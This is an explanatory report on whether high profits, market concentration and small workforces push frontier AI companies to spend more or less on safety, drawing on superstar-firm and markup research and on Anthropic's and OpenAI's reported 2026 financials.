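# Market power, small workforces and safety spending at AI companies

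## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Frontier AI companies train models that are at or near the highest level of capability of their day. A few of them earn very large revenues with small workforces, and they compete for markets in which the leader may end up with most of the profit. Their systems can also cause harm. Criminals use them for fraud and cyberattacks, the systems give wrong advice to people who rely on it, and some researchers fear that future systems could escape human control. A company can lower these risks by giving up money and time, and it mostly decides for itself how much to give up. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management in the industry remained voluntary, though a few governments had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

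Such companies have economic reasons both to be careful and to hurry. A very profitable company can afford to be careful, and a serious accident could cost it the profits it already has. But if the market rewards the leader far more than the runner-up, a rival may get ahead during each extra week of testing. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 overview of AI dangers, describes how one company could cut its safety work to move faster and the others could match the cut. All of them would then invest less in safety than they would prefer, while their relative positions would hardly change.

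### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment here means money, staff time or computing power that a company spends, or delay that it accepts, to lower the chance or size of harm from its AI systems. One example is evaluation, in which staff test before a release whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. Other examples are alignment research, which looks for ways to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend, and security that stops thieves from copying a model. A company may also open a new model to a small group of users first, watch for misuse after release, or pay outsiders to attack its system and report the weak points.

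The cost of delaying a model's release is easy to overlook because the company never receives a bill for it. A published safety budget could therefore leave it out, even when it is the largest cost of testing. Suppose a new model would add $20 million a day to profit. Three more weeks of testing would then cost $420 million in lost profit, even if the testers' salaries came to only a few million.

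*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for frontier AI, points out that the line between safety and ordinary product quality is also blurred. If a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, training it not to do so makes it both safer and a better product. One company might count the whole cost of that training as safety investment and another might count none of it, so figures from different companies are hard to compare.

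A company's safety investment and its safety share can also move in opposite directions. The safety share is safety investment as a fraction of the company's total computing power or research budget. If a company spends $200 million of a $2 billion research budget on safety one year and $500 million of a $10 billion budget the next, its safety investment is two and a half times as large, but its safety share has fallen from 10 percent to 5 percent. The company can therefore truthfully announce record spending on safety even though safety receives a smaller share of its budget.

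Whether the amount or the share of safety spending matters more depends on the hazard. A fixed set of tests costs about the same whether the research budget is $2 billion or $10 billion, so the amount is the better guide for that kind of work. If every new line of research brings new ways for a system to fail, the safety staff in this example have perhaps five times as much to check with two and a half times the resources, so the share is more informative. The share also depends on which total is used. A team with many researchers and few computer chips will have a large share of the payroll but a small share of the computing power.

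### Harm that the company does not pay for

External harm is harm that falls on people other than the company and its customers, and that the company does not pay for. Bengio and colleagues give the example of intimate images made with AI without the consent of the people shown, who suffer psychological and social harm.

Suppose a safeguard costs $40 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a bad accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The accident would cost the company $1 billion in lost business and do $9 billion of damage to outsiders, who could not recover the money. The safeguard is therefore worth $10 million a year to the company (1 percent of $1 billion) and $100 million a year to the company and outsiders combined (1 percent of $10 billion). A company that considers only its profit will turn it down, even though its total benefit is two and a half times its price.

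The answer changes if the company has more to lose. If courts made it pay half of the outsiders' damage, its own loss would be $5.5 billion and the safeguard would be worth $55 million to it, so it would buy the safeguard. It would also buy it without any legal liability if the accident would wipe out $5 billion of its future profits, since its loss would then be $6 billion and the safeguard would be worth $60 million. Large future profits can therefore partly substitute for legal liability, but only for accidents that hurt the company itself. Bengio and colleagues note that incentives to invest in safety are weaker when harm is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace.

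### Few companies can still be fierce rivals

Market concentration is the degree to which a few companies hold most of a market's sales. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index: square each company's percentage share and add up the results. The example in the US Justice Department's *Appendix A Herfindahl-Hirschman Index Calculations* is a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent:

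30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600

The index would be 5,200 for shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, and it reaches its maximum of 10,000 when one company has the whole market. Under the Justice Department's *Guideline 1*, which officials use to judge mergers, a market above 1,800 is "highly concentrated". Four companies score at least 2,500, which is the score when their shares are equal. Every market with four or fewer companies is therefore above the threshold, however hard those companies compete.

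Even two companies may compete very hard. If they sell the same product at the same cost and compete on price, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price falls to cost. Economists call this Bertrand competition. The index for two equal firms is 5,000, yet neither makes money on an extra sale. Conversely, Syverson (2019) observes in *Macroeconomics and Market Power* that a market of many small sellers can have a very low index while each seller has considerable power over its own price.

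Syverson's main objection to the index is that concentration results from competition rather than determining it. Two standard models show the consequences. In the first, the Cournot model, more concentration does mean weaker competition. Companies sell identical goods and each decides how much to produce. The average profit margin, as a fraction of the price, equals the index (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 2, an index of 2,600 gives a margin of 13 percent and an index of 5,200 gives 26 percent.

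Syverson then simplifies a model by the economists Marc Melitz and Gianmarco Ottaviano in which the relationship is reversed. In the model, companies pay a fixed sum to enter an industry before they know how efficient they will be, and those with high costs drop out. If the barrier to customers switching between sellers falls to an eighth of its former level, the average margin and an entrant's chance of survival both halve. Expected profit must still cover the sum paid to enter, so the average survivor's profit doubles. Sales also shift towards the most efficient companies, which raises concentration. An outside observer would see a concentrated industry with high profits, even though competition has become tougher.

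The same ambiguity affects markups (price divided by the cost of producing one more unit). Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024) argue in *Trends in Competition in the United States* that a rise in concentration or markups is equally consistent with competition weakening and with efficient companies winning. Counting frontier AI companies or looking at their profits therefore cannot show how much pressure they put on one another.

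### When the leader takes most of the profit

In a winner-take-most market, a small lead in quality or timing brings most of the profit. This is different from concentration, which describes how companies divide today's sales. *Concentrating on the Fall of the Labor Share* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2017) uses the phrase and connects this kind of competition with the growth of "superstar" firms, which are highly profitable and pay a small part of their income to labour.

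Suppose two companies will share $10 billion of future profit. Each has an equal chance of leading, but a month of extra safety testing would lower one company's chance from 50 to 40 percent. If the leader gets $9 billion and the follower $1 billion, the month costs that company a tenth of the $8 billion difference, or $800 million on average. If the split is $5.5 billion to $4.5 billion, the month costs $100 million on average. The cost of extra testing therefore depends on the gap between the leader's profit and the follower's, even when the number of companies and the total profit stay the same.

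Markets can become like this over time. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe how the hope of monopoly profits drew many companies into digital platforms in the early 2000s. These companies ran losses for years until a shake-out left one or a few of them with those profits. Korinek and Vipra think AI could follow the same course, partly because a company with the best model can use it to build the next one faster. They also see differences, such as that a chatbot, unlike a social network, becomes only a little more useful to each person when others join. It is still unclear how far AI markets will tip towards a single company.

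The conclusion that a race lowers safety investment also assumes that safety work adds less to a company's speed than other uses of the same money. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), an early paper on the problem, makes this assumption explicit. It is true by definition for a month's delay, but it may well be false for research that makes a model follow instructions reliably, because customers want that too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore allows that a race can produce too little or too much safety research, depending on how the returns to safety research compare with those to other research.

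### High profit, few rivals and few employees

People who discuss AI companies often treat these three conditions as one. Each could push safety investment up or down, and for different reasons.

How high profit affects safety depends largely on whether the company already has the money or hopes to win it. Existing profits can pay for testing, and the company would lose them if an accident shut it down. Profits that it would earn only if it takes the lead give it a reason to hurry. A company can also spend its profits on speed instead of safety, and its shareholders may want quick results. Revenue is a poor measure of profit here because a company with enormous sales can spend all the proceeds on computing power.

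Restraint should be easier with few rivals, because three companies can reach an agreement and watch one another more easily than thirty can. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which fragmentation, the division of an industry among more companies, shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. But a company has less reason to fear disappointing customers who have nowhere else to go. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms that build competing products on one supplier's AI model and pay for the accidents it causes. A firm that prevents accidents lowers its own costs and takes sales from the others, so competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. The supplier may invest too little, because its fees capture only part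 of the benefit. The model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that the competing firms bear the cost of accidents themselves, so its result has little bearing on external harm, which would remain a problem even for a company with no rivals.

The effect of a small workforce is the least obvious. With fewer staff, a company may have nobody free to check a colleague's work, and fewer people who might object or warn outsiders. But a small group of specialists who are hard to replace can threaten to leave, and managers in a small organisation may hear bad news sooner. Revenue per employee (yearly sales divided by the number of staff) is not enough to judge the effect, since a company can also improve safety by spending on computing power or outside testers. The share of staff who work on safety can mislead too, because a safety team of 200 is 10% of a company of 2,000 and 0.2% of a company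 of 100,000, but may do the same work in both.

The three conditions tend to occur together, so a simple comparison between companies rarely shows which one made the difference. The most useful cases are those where one condition changes and the others don't, such as when a new competitor arrives or a plant cuts its staff.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Data on firms across the economy can show how often high profits, concentration and small workforces occur together, but they include no figures on safety. Economic theory can show which assumptions lead to more safety investment and which to less, but not which assumptions hold or how large the effects are. Researchers running experiments can change the prize or the number of rivals and hold everything else constant, which makes cause and effect much clearer, but the participants play for small sums and their choices don't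 put anyone at risk of harm.

Banks, nuclear plants, airlines and hospitals have long records of actual failures with money at stake. They also have inspectors and settled rules on who pays for an accident, so findings from those industries may depend on institutions that AI still lacks. Studies of staffing can separate the effect of workforce size from the effect of an employer's profits. Legal records of agreements among dominant companies show whether a few rivals can restrain one another, and whether they did so to protect the public or themselves.

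The conduct of the AI companies is the most direct evidence, but there is little of it because the companies are few and their history is short. Outsiders also see mostly what the companies choose to publish, which is far less than the companies know about their own systems and safety problems.

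## What studies of superstar firms and markups measured

High profits, large market shares and small payrolls occur together in many industries besides AI. Two papers published in 2020 have shaped how economists discuss this combination. One tracked wages and the other prices and costs, and both found that the gap between a minority of firms and the rest had widened. Their data end in 2012 and 2016, so neither covers the AI boom.

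### Sales moved to firms with low labour shares

A firm's labour share is the part of its value added that it pays to its workers. Value added is sales minus the cost of materials, energy and other bought-in inputs. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) tried to explain why the labour share had fallen in the United States. They mainly used data from the Economic Census, which the US government conducts every five years, for 1982 to 2012. The data covered 676 industries in manufacturing, retail, wholesale, services, finance, and utilities and transport. The business sites included account for about 80 percent of US jobs and output.

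In their model, a firm's labour share equals the output elasticity of labour (the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1 percent more labour) divided by the markup. If the elasticity is 0.6, a firm that charges 1.2 times the cost of producing one more unit pays half of its value added to workers, and a firm that charges 1.5 times that cost pays 40 percent.

Labour shares fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. In manufacturing, if the four largest firms' share of an industry's sales rose by 10 percentage points over five years, payroll's share of value added typically fell by about 1.5 points more than in an industry where the top four's share stayed the same. The census has no value-added figures for the other five sectors, so Autor and colleagues compared payroll with sales there and found the same pattern. The relationship was almost twice as strong in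 high-tech industries as elsewhere. When they measured concentration by employees instead of sales, the relationship disappeared, because the leading firms had gained sales without hiring in proportion.

Superstar firms can employ many people, because they have few workers relative to their sales but their sales can be enormous. The share of US employees who worked at firms with more than 5,000 staff rose from 28 percent in 1987 to 34 percent in 2016. A retailer and an AI company may have the same low labour share, yet the retailer may have plenty of people to inspect its warehouses while the AI company may have only a handful who understand a particular model. Evidence about superstar firms therefore cannot be used as evidence about small workforces.

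The paper's most striking result concerns how the labour share fell. An industry's labour share can fall even if no firm changes how it divides its income. In an industry with two firms of equal size, one paying 70 percent of its value added to workers and the other 30 percent, the labour share is 50 percent. If the second firm grows to three quarters of the industry, the labour share drops to 40 percent.

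Labour's share of value added in US manufacturing, counting fringe benefits as well as wages, fell by 18.5 percentage points between 1982 and 2012. The shift of business towards surviving firms with low labour shares accounted for 18.7 points, and the effects of firms entering and leaving roughly cancelled out. The average surviving firm's own labour share fell by only 0.24 points, but this average gives every firm equal weight. When Autor and colleagues used methods that give large firms more weight, they found that labour shares had also fallen inside the largest firms.

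### How economists estimate a markup

A low labour share suggests a high markup, but companies do not publish the cost of producing one more unit. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, inferred it from the accounts of publicly traded US companies between 1955 and 2016. Their formula is:

markup = output elasticity of a variable input × (revenue ÷ spending on that input)

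Variable inputs are those a firm can adjust within the year, such as materials. Suppose a firm sells 100 units at $1 each and spends $50 on variable inputs, with an output elasticity of 0.85. Using 1 percent more of these inputs costs $0.50 and yields 0.85 more units, so one more unit costs about $0.59. The price is 1.70 times that cost, which matches the formula: 0.85 × (100 ÷ 50) = 1.70.

The method assumes that firms minimize their costs and cannot influence the prices of their inputs, but it requires no information about customers or rivals. Revenue and the "cost of goods sold", which covers the direct costs of production, appear in firms' accounts. De Loecker and colleagues used the cost of goods sold as their variable input, but they had to estimate the elasticity statistically.

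"The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications", by De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, found that the average markup, weighted by sales, rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. The median did not change, while the 90th percentile rose from 1.5 to 2.5. About two thirds of the rise in the average came from sales moving to firms that already had high markups. Autor and colleagues found a similar pattern for labour shares.

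Profits rose by much less than markups. After overheads and the cost of capital, the average profit rate went from about 1 percent of sales to about 8 percent. A markup excludes what a firm must spend before it can sell anything. An AI company that spends heavily on training could therefore charge several times the cost of answering one more question and still lose money.

### Why the estimates disagree

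The estimated markup depends heavily on which costs count as variable. Suppose the firm in the example also spends $20 on marketing, and an economist decides that this cost rises with output too. Variable cost is now $70, and the markup falls to 0.85 × (100 ÷ 70) = 1.21. That one decision changes the estimate by more than the rise that De Loecker and colleagues reported for 1980 to 2016. The example keeps the elasticity at 0.85, but a new estimate for the wider set of costs would probably be higher and could offset much of the fall.

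Traina (2018), in *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?*, made this change with real accounts by adding marketing and management expenses. According to ProMarket's *Are Markups Increasing* (2018), the markup measured with direct production costs alone rose from 15 percent above marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) in 1980 to 40 percent. With the added expenses, it is about 13 percent and shows no meaningful rise. Direct production costs fell from roughly 88 percent of operating costs in 1951 to 78 percent, so a measure that counts only those costs overstates markups by more each decade. De Loecker and colleagues accept that overheads grew from 15 to 21 percent of total cost, but point out that markups grew by more and that profits also rose.

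A newer dispute is about which companies belong in the sample. In a comment on the paper, Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) found that its code left out 27 percent of the available observations, a restriction the paper did not report. Most of the missing observations came from companies that do not list overheads separately, which US accounting rules allow. Ford, Delta Airlines and Citigroup have all reported this way in some years.

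When Benkard and colleagues restored these observations, the average markup still ended at a similar level in 2016, but finance and insurance accounted for almost all of the rise. Much of that rise was an accounting artefact, because lenders' accounts count the interest they receive as revenue but usually don't count the interest they pay as a direct cost. On this measure, the mortgage company Fannie Mae had a markup of 2,130 percent in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average rose only from just below 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35, and markups within existing firms fell.

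De Loecker and colleagues replied in October 2025 that a few small drug companies with costs but almost no sales had distorted the new estimates, according to the abstract reproduced on the Japanese economics blog himaginary (2025). Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole drug industry and got nearly the same modest rise in markups.

Company accounts also record revenue but not the number of units sold. Truth on the Market's *What We Know About the Rise in Markups* (2024) lists this among the method's main weaknesses, and the economist Steve Bond and co-authors examined it in 2021. A firm with market power must lower its price to sell more, so its revenue grows more slowly than its output. If the firm in the first example maximises its profit, it expands until another $0.50 of inputs (1 percent more) brings in $0.50 of revenue (0.5 percent more). An economist who works from revenue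 will then estimate an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.85, and the formula will give 0.5 × (100 ÷ 50) = 1, or no markup. It would give 1 for any profit-maximising firm, however much market power it had. De Loecker and colleagues describe control variables meant to deal with price differences, but Benkard and colleagues found that the code for the main estimate did not use them.

Changes in technology can also look like changes in market power, because the formula depends on the elasticity. Foster, Haltiwanger and Tuttle estimated elasticities directly from census data and found a smaller rise in markups, according to Benkard and colleagues. The choice of statistical method also affects estimates for the same firms. *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Production Functions Invariant to Productivity Dynamics* (2026) reports a median markup of 1.027 with a standard method and 0.926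 with a new one. The lower figure would mean that the typical firm sells below its marginal cost.

*Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (2026) describes the markup in this approach as a residual, the value that makes the firm's cost equation balance. The measured markup therefore reflects both mistakes elsewhere in the equation and an employer's power to pay workers less than they add to revenue. In *Price Markups or Wage Markdowns?*, Ren and Zhang (2025) used US census data to separate this power over wages from markups on prices. They found that price markups had been stable and that growing power over wages explained the rise in market power.

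Basu (2019), in *Are Price-Cost Markups Rising in the United States?*, had already concluded that existing methods could not distinguish stable markups from modestly rising ones. Baker and Scott Morton still defend the broader case for rising market power, arguing in ProMarket that studies with very different methods and weaknesses reached the same conclusion. The size of the average increase is in serious doubt, but there is better evidence that the gap between firms has widened. Even in the fuller sample that excludes finance, Benkard and colleagues found that sales had moved towards high-markup firms and that markups at the top had risen, though by about half as much.

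### Concentration depends on where the market ends

Measures of concentration have a similar weakness, because census industries are broader than the markets in which customers usually choose. For example, ten products might have equal sales, each made by a different company that makes nothing else. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is then 10,000 for each product and 1,000 for the ten together. Suppose the two most efficient companies expand into all ten products, split each market equally and drive out the other eight. Every customer now has two sellers to choose from instead of one, so the index for each product falls to 5,000. But the index for the ten together also becomes 5,000, which makes the industry look five times as concentrated as before.

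*Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power* (Miller, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang as evidence that concentration may also be falling in narrowly defined US product markets. A census of domestic producers leaves out foreign rivals. *The Myth of Declining Competition* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that rejects the idea of a general decline in competition, reports that including net imports tends to make industrial categories look much less concentrated. When Autor and colleagues accounted for imports in manufacturing, the link between concentration and falling labour shares barely weakened.

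### Two explanations and what they imply for investment

None of these studies measured safety, and neither the census nor standard company accounts list safety spending separately. The markup would not reveal it indirectly either, because a company that records its safety tests as research or overhead can double them without changing the revenue or direct costs used in the formula. If it delays a product by a month for safety reasons, its accounts will show lower sales but no safety expense. The studies do have implications for investment in general, which depend on why superstar firms became so dominant.

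Autor and colleagues mostly favour an efficiency explanation, in which sales flow to the most productive companies because customers have become better at comparing sellers or technology has given large firms an advantage. A leader in such a market has to keep investing because its customers will leave if it falls behind. The rival explanation is that leaders are entrenched because weak antitrust enforcement, licensing rules or other barriers protect them from competition. A protected leader gains less from improving its product and can pay out its profits instead. Syverson warned in a 2019 paper for Brookings that a general growth in market power would probably reduce investment and innovation.

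A company can fit both explanations at different times if it wins customers with a better product and then keeps competitors out. Neither explanation determines how much of its investment goes to safety. An efficient leader under pressure may spend heavily on what attracts customers, including reliability but perhaps not protection for people who aren't its customers. An entrenched leader can more easily delay a release but has less commercial reason to do so.

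The evidence leans towards efficiency as the reason firms became dominant. Autor and colleagues found that sales had mainly moved between firms, whereas a simple weakening of competition should have lowered labour shares at most firms in an industry that was becoming more concentrated. Trends in Europe were similar despite stricter antitrust enforcement. Miller's review of long-run studies of individual industries also attributes much of the change to technology and finds no sign that weak antitrust enforcement added to market power. In *Do Increasing Markups Matter?*, Berry, Gaynor and Scott Morton (2019) explain that investment can raise markups when firms spend more on fixed costs to make each additional unit cheaper. But they also report evidence from some industries that mergers raised prices.

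Findings on investment conflict. Autor and colleagues found that patents per worker, capital per worker and productivity grew faster in manufacturing industries that were becoming more concentrated, though the correlations were weak, at about 0.13 or less. They also found that concentration rose more where new patents were slower to cite earlier ones. This suggests that ideas were spreading more slowly from leaders to followers, which is closer to what entrenchment would predict.

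Gutiérrez and Philippon (2017) were more pessimistic. As De Loecker and colleagues summarise their work, weaker domestic competition was the main cause of rising concentration, and it lowered firms' investment, especially industry leaders' spending on intangible assets. Intangible assets include research and software, and would include most safety research. This does not directly contradict the results of Autor and colleagues, who compared whole industries and did not track what the leaders spent. Capital per worker, one of their measures, can rise simply because an industry has cut its staff.

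## What AI companies' accounts and market shares show

The studies of superstar firms relied on census records and the accounts of listed companies. Until late 2026, outsiders had only leaks and selective announcements for the two largest specialist AI developers. On October 26 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. On November 2 it filed an amendment, *S-1/A-1*, with third-quarter results. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, remains private, and its publicly known figures come mostly from reporters who have spoken to investors or seen internal documents.

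Anthropic's November offering, the largest ever, raised $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). That valuation was more than 40 times the previous year's revenue, so buyers were paying mainly for future profits. They also got little control, because the seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board.

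### Revenue per employee

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the numbers from the filing. Anthropic reported revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee for the preceding 12 months, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. Its total revenue over those 12 months was about $35.3 billion, or $6.66 million for each of the 5,300 employees.

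The staff bill offers another check. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reported the cost of pay for the third quarter of 2026 (July to September) and an average of $106,920 per employee per month:

$1.7 billion ÷ 3 months ÷ $106,920 = 5,300 employees

The match is so exact that Kabir probably used the same headcount to work out the average, in which case the staff bill does not independently confirm the headcount. Anthropic was hiring throughout the quarter, so it probably had fewer than 5,300 people on average and paid them somewhat more than $107,000 a month each.

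OpenAI's revenue per employee is much less certain. SaaStr, a blog by an investor in software companies, divided revenue of about $24 billion by about 4,500 staff to get $5.3 million. OpenAI has since grown, and Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that it took in $10 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, annual revenue would be $40 billion, or $8.9 million per employee if OpenAI still has 4,500 staff and $5 million if it now has 8,000.

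| Company | Calculation | Revenue per employee | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $35.3 billion ÷ 5,300 | over $6.6 million | EconoTimes |
| OpenAI | $24 billion ÷ 4,500 | $5.3 million | SaaStr |
| Nvidia | annual report | $5.1 million | Epoch AI |
| Apple | $416 billion ÷ 164,000 | $2.5 million | SaaStr |
| Alphabet | $403 billion ÷ 190,820 | $2.1 million | SaaStr |

The research group Epoch AI compares revenue per employee at Anthropic and OpenAI with that at Nvidia, Google, Apple and Meta. It takes the four large companies' figures from their annual reports, but it estimates the two AI developers' current headcounts because reports of their revenue are more recent than reports of their staff. It assumes that each workforce has kept growing at its average rate over the six months before its last reported headcount. If a company grew from 3,200 to 4,000 people in those six months,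 Epoch AI would estimate that it had 5,000 six months later. With revenue of $30 billion, that would be $6 million per employee. If hiring had in fact stopped at 4,000, the true figure would be $7.5 million. Epoch AI also warns that a headcount in a news story may already be months old when the story appears.

The choice of revenue figure matters just as much for a company growing this fast. SaaStr divided Anthropic's annualised revenue of $47 billion by 5,000 employees to get $9.4 million per employee. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four and dividing by 5,300 employees gives $12.8 million for the same year.

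Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently. When a customer buys access through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic records the whole price as revenue, while OpenAI records only its own share, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 (Lorica, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*). If the cloud companies kept a fifth of the money from those sales, OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's reported revenue by almost 10 percent, and its revenue per employee from $6.6 million to about $6 million.

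### Computing costs far more than staff

A law firm or bank with revenue of $6 million per employee would probably be extremely profitable, because pay is one of its largest costs. AI developers spend most of their money on other things. For every $100 of revenue in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $55 on computing and infrastructure, $19 on staff and $30 on everything else. It therefore made an operating loss of about $4, the amount by which its running costs exceeded its revenue.

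The second quarter on its own was profitable, but in the third Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company attributed the loss mainly to two items. It spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts, and it took a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations. The short-notice computing cost about three times as much as the quarter's staff bill.

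Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion. Most of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that converts into shares worth $1 billion, and the company's value then triples. The company now owes shares worth $3 billion, so it must record a $2 billion loss, although it has paid nobody and its business has done well. This charge therefore does not show whether Anthropic can afford safety work.

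Anthropic also reports an "adjusted" profit margin that leaves out pay in shares and the donation charge. This margin was 15 percent of revenue in the third quarter, down from 19 percent in the second, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). It probably overstates Anthropic's profitability. The donation charge may be unusual, but a company that pays its specialists largely in shares would have to pay them some other way if it stopped.

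OpenAI is much further from making a profit. Dina reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, which means OpenAI spent about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue. Landymore gives an operating loss of $13.5 billion, which presumably includes costs that the adjusted figure omits. Both OpenAI and Anthropic could still pay for a great deal of safety research, though largely with investors' money. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a source quoted by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

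Anthropic has signed commitments to spend about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examined $630 billion of these deals in the October filing and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70 percent of them by value, or $441 billion. If a longer safety test delays a new model, these bills still come due on schedule while Anthropic waits for the model's revenue. Large fixed commitments therefore make delay more expensive, even for a company with plenty of cash.

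### Whether training belongs in the margin

An AI company's measured markup depends heavily on whether training counts as a variable cost. Korinek and Vipra treat the initial training of a model as a fixed cost, because the developer pays it once no matter how many customers use the model. Adapting the model to a particular use is another, smaller fixed cost. Only the computing that produces answers for customers varies with sales.

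Anthropic's second-quarter margin depends heavily on whether training counts as a variable cost. Tully gives revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion, including training. If half of the computing costs went to serving customers and half to training and research, counting only the first half as variable makes revenue 4.1 times variable spending and the margin 76 percent. Counting both halves lowers the ratio to 2.1 and the margin to 52 percent. After all operating costs, the margin was 8 percent.

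Profit also depends on how long a model keeps selling. A model that costs $6 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month above the cost of serving customers would break even after six months and make $18 billion if it sold for two years. The evidence suggests that models do not sell for long. According to Lorica, more than 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models it had released in the six months before September. Lorica concludes that the company cannot easily slow down development.

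Training is therefore a fixed cost of each model but a recurring cost of staying in the market. It makes sense to leave training out when judging whether prices exceed the cost of one more answer, but it has to be included when judging how much a company could spend on safety year after year. A developer that skipped a generation of models would look very profitable for a few months, until its customers found something better.

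### Why one company might win

Korinek and Vipra's argument for concentration begins with economies of scale. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and 1 cent for each answer. A company that sells 100 billion answers has an average cost of 3 cents, while one that sells a trillion has an average cost of 1.2 cents, so it can undercut its smaller rival at a profit.

How many companies survive also depends on the size of the market. If developers together earn $60 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, and each must spend $10 billion a year on training, the market can support six developers. If training costs then triple while those earnings only double, it can support four. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models had been growing about threefold a year, but they could not tell whether costs or profits would grow faster. Revenue has kept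 up so far, though the comparison is rough because the estimate of training costs comes from earlier years. You and Bye found that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5-fold by August 2026, to a yearly rate of $105 billion.

AI-assisted research could also help the leader pull away, and Anthropic expects this effect to be large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads such research as the core of Anthropic's business plan and notes the company's claim that it would lose to rivals without it. According to Rijo, Anthropic also told investors that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. But if all the leading developers have similar tools, their research may speed up together and their ranking may stay the same. The leader would gain most if it had a much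 better model that it kept for its own researchers.

Switching costs are another possible barrier. Korinek and Vipra argue that inertia makes users much harder for a competitor to win over, and that flat-fee subscriptions discourage people from paying for several services. But Lorica points out that many of Anthropic's large customers can cut their spending without waiting for a long contract to end. Customers' rapid moves to new models are harder to interpret, because a customer who replaces one Claude model with another has not left Anthropic.

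OpenAI's experience in the autumn of 2026 fits both views. Its latest model, GPT-6.2, had a poor reception, and at the end of November the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and roughly 20 percent below its target. Growth stopped quickly, but there was no sign of existing customers leaving in large numbers.

### Falling prices and changing leaders

Korinek and Vipra described a very competitive market in November 2024. Sixteen developers had overtaken the original GPT-4, which had been far ahead a year earlier. When users compared answers without a strong favourite, the top-ranked model beat the second in only about 55 percent of cases. The cost of producing a given amount of text with OpenAI's models had fallen by 92 percent in less than 20 months. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of serving customers, a situation close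 to the Bertrand competition described earlier.

Prices are still under pressure. Discounts and price cuts on new models reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, Nolan reported. That is 3.5 percent of third-quarter revenue. Aggressive price cuts also helped OpenAI regain momentum, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Margins can still grow when prices fall, because the cost of running a model falls too. In early 2025 Anthropic earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, and by the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08. Its adjusted margin then narrowed, mainly because of expensive short-term computing and to a lesser extent because of price cuts.

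The ranking of the companies has also changed. Products from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft accounted for 69 percent of spending on generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) at the end of 2023, according to figures collected by Korinek and Vipra. Anthropic first passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and led by $17 billion to $10 billion in the third, although its way of counting cloud sales exaggerates the lead. OpenAI's strong early position did not secure its lead, but a series of companies could still each take most of the profit for a while. A company that was behind would then have good reason to hurry.

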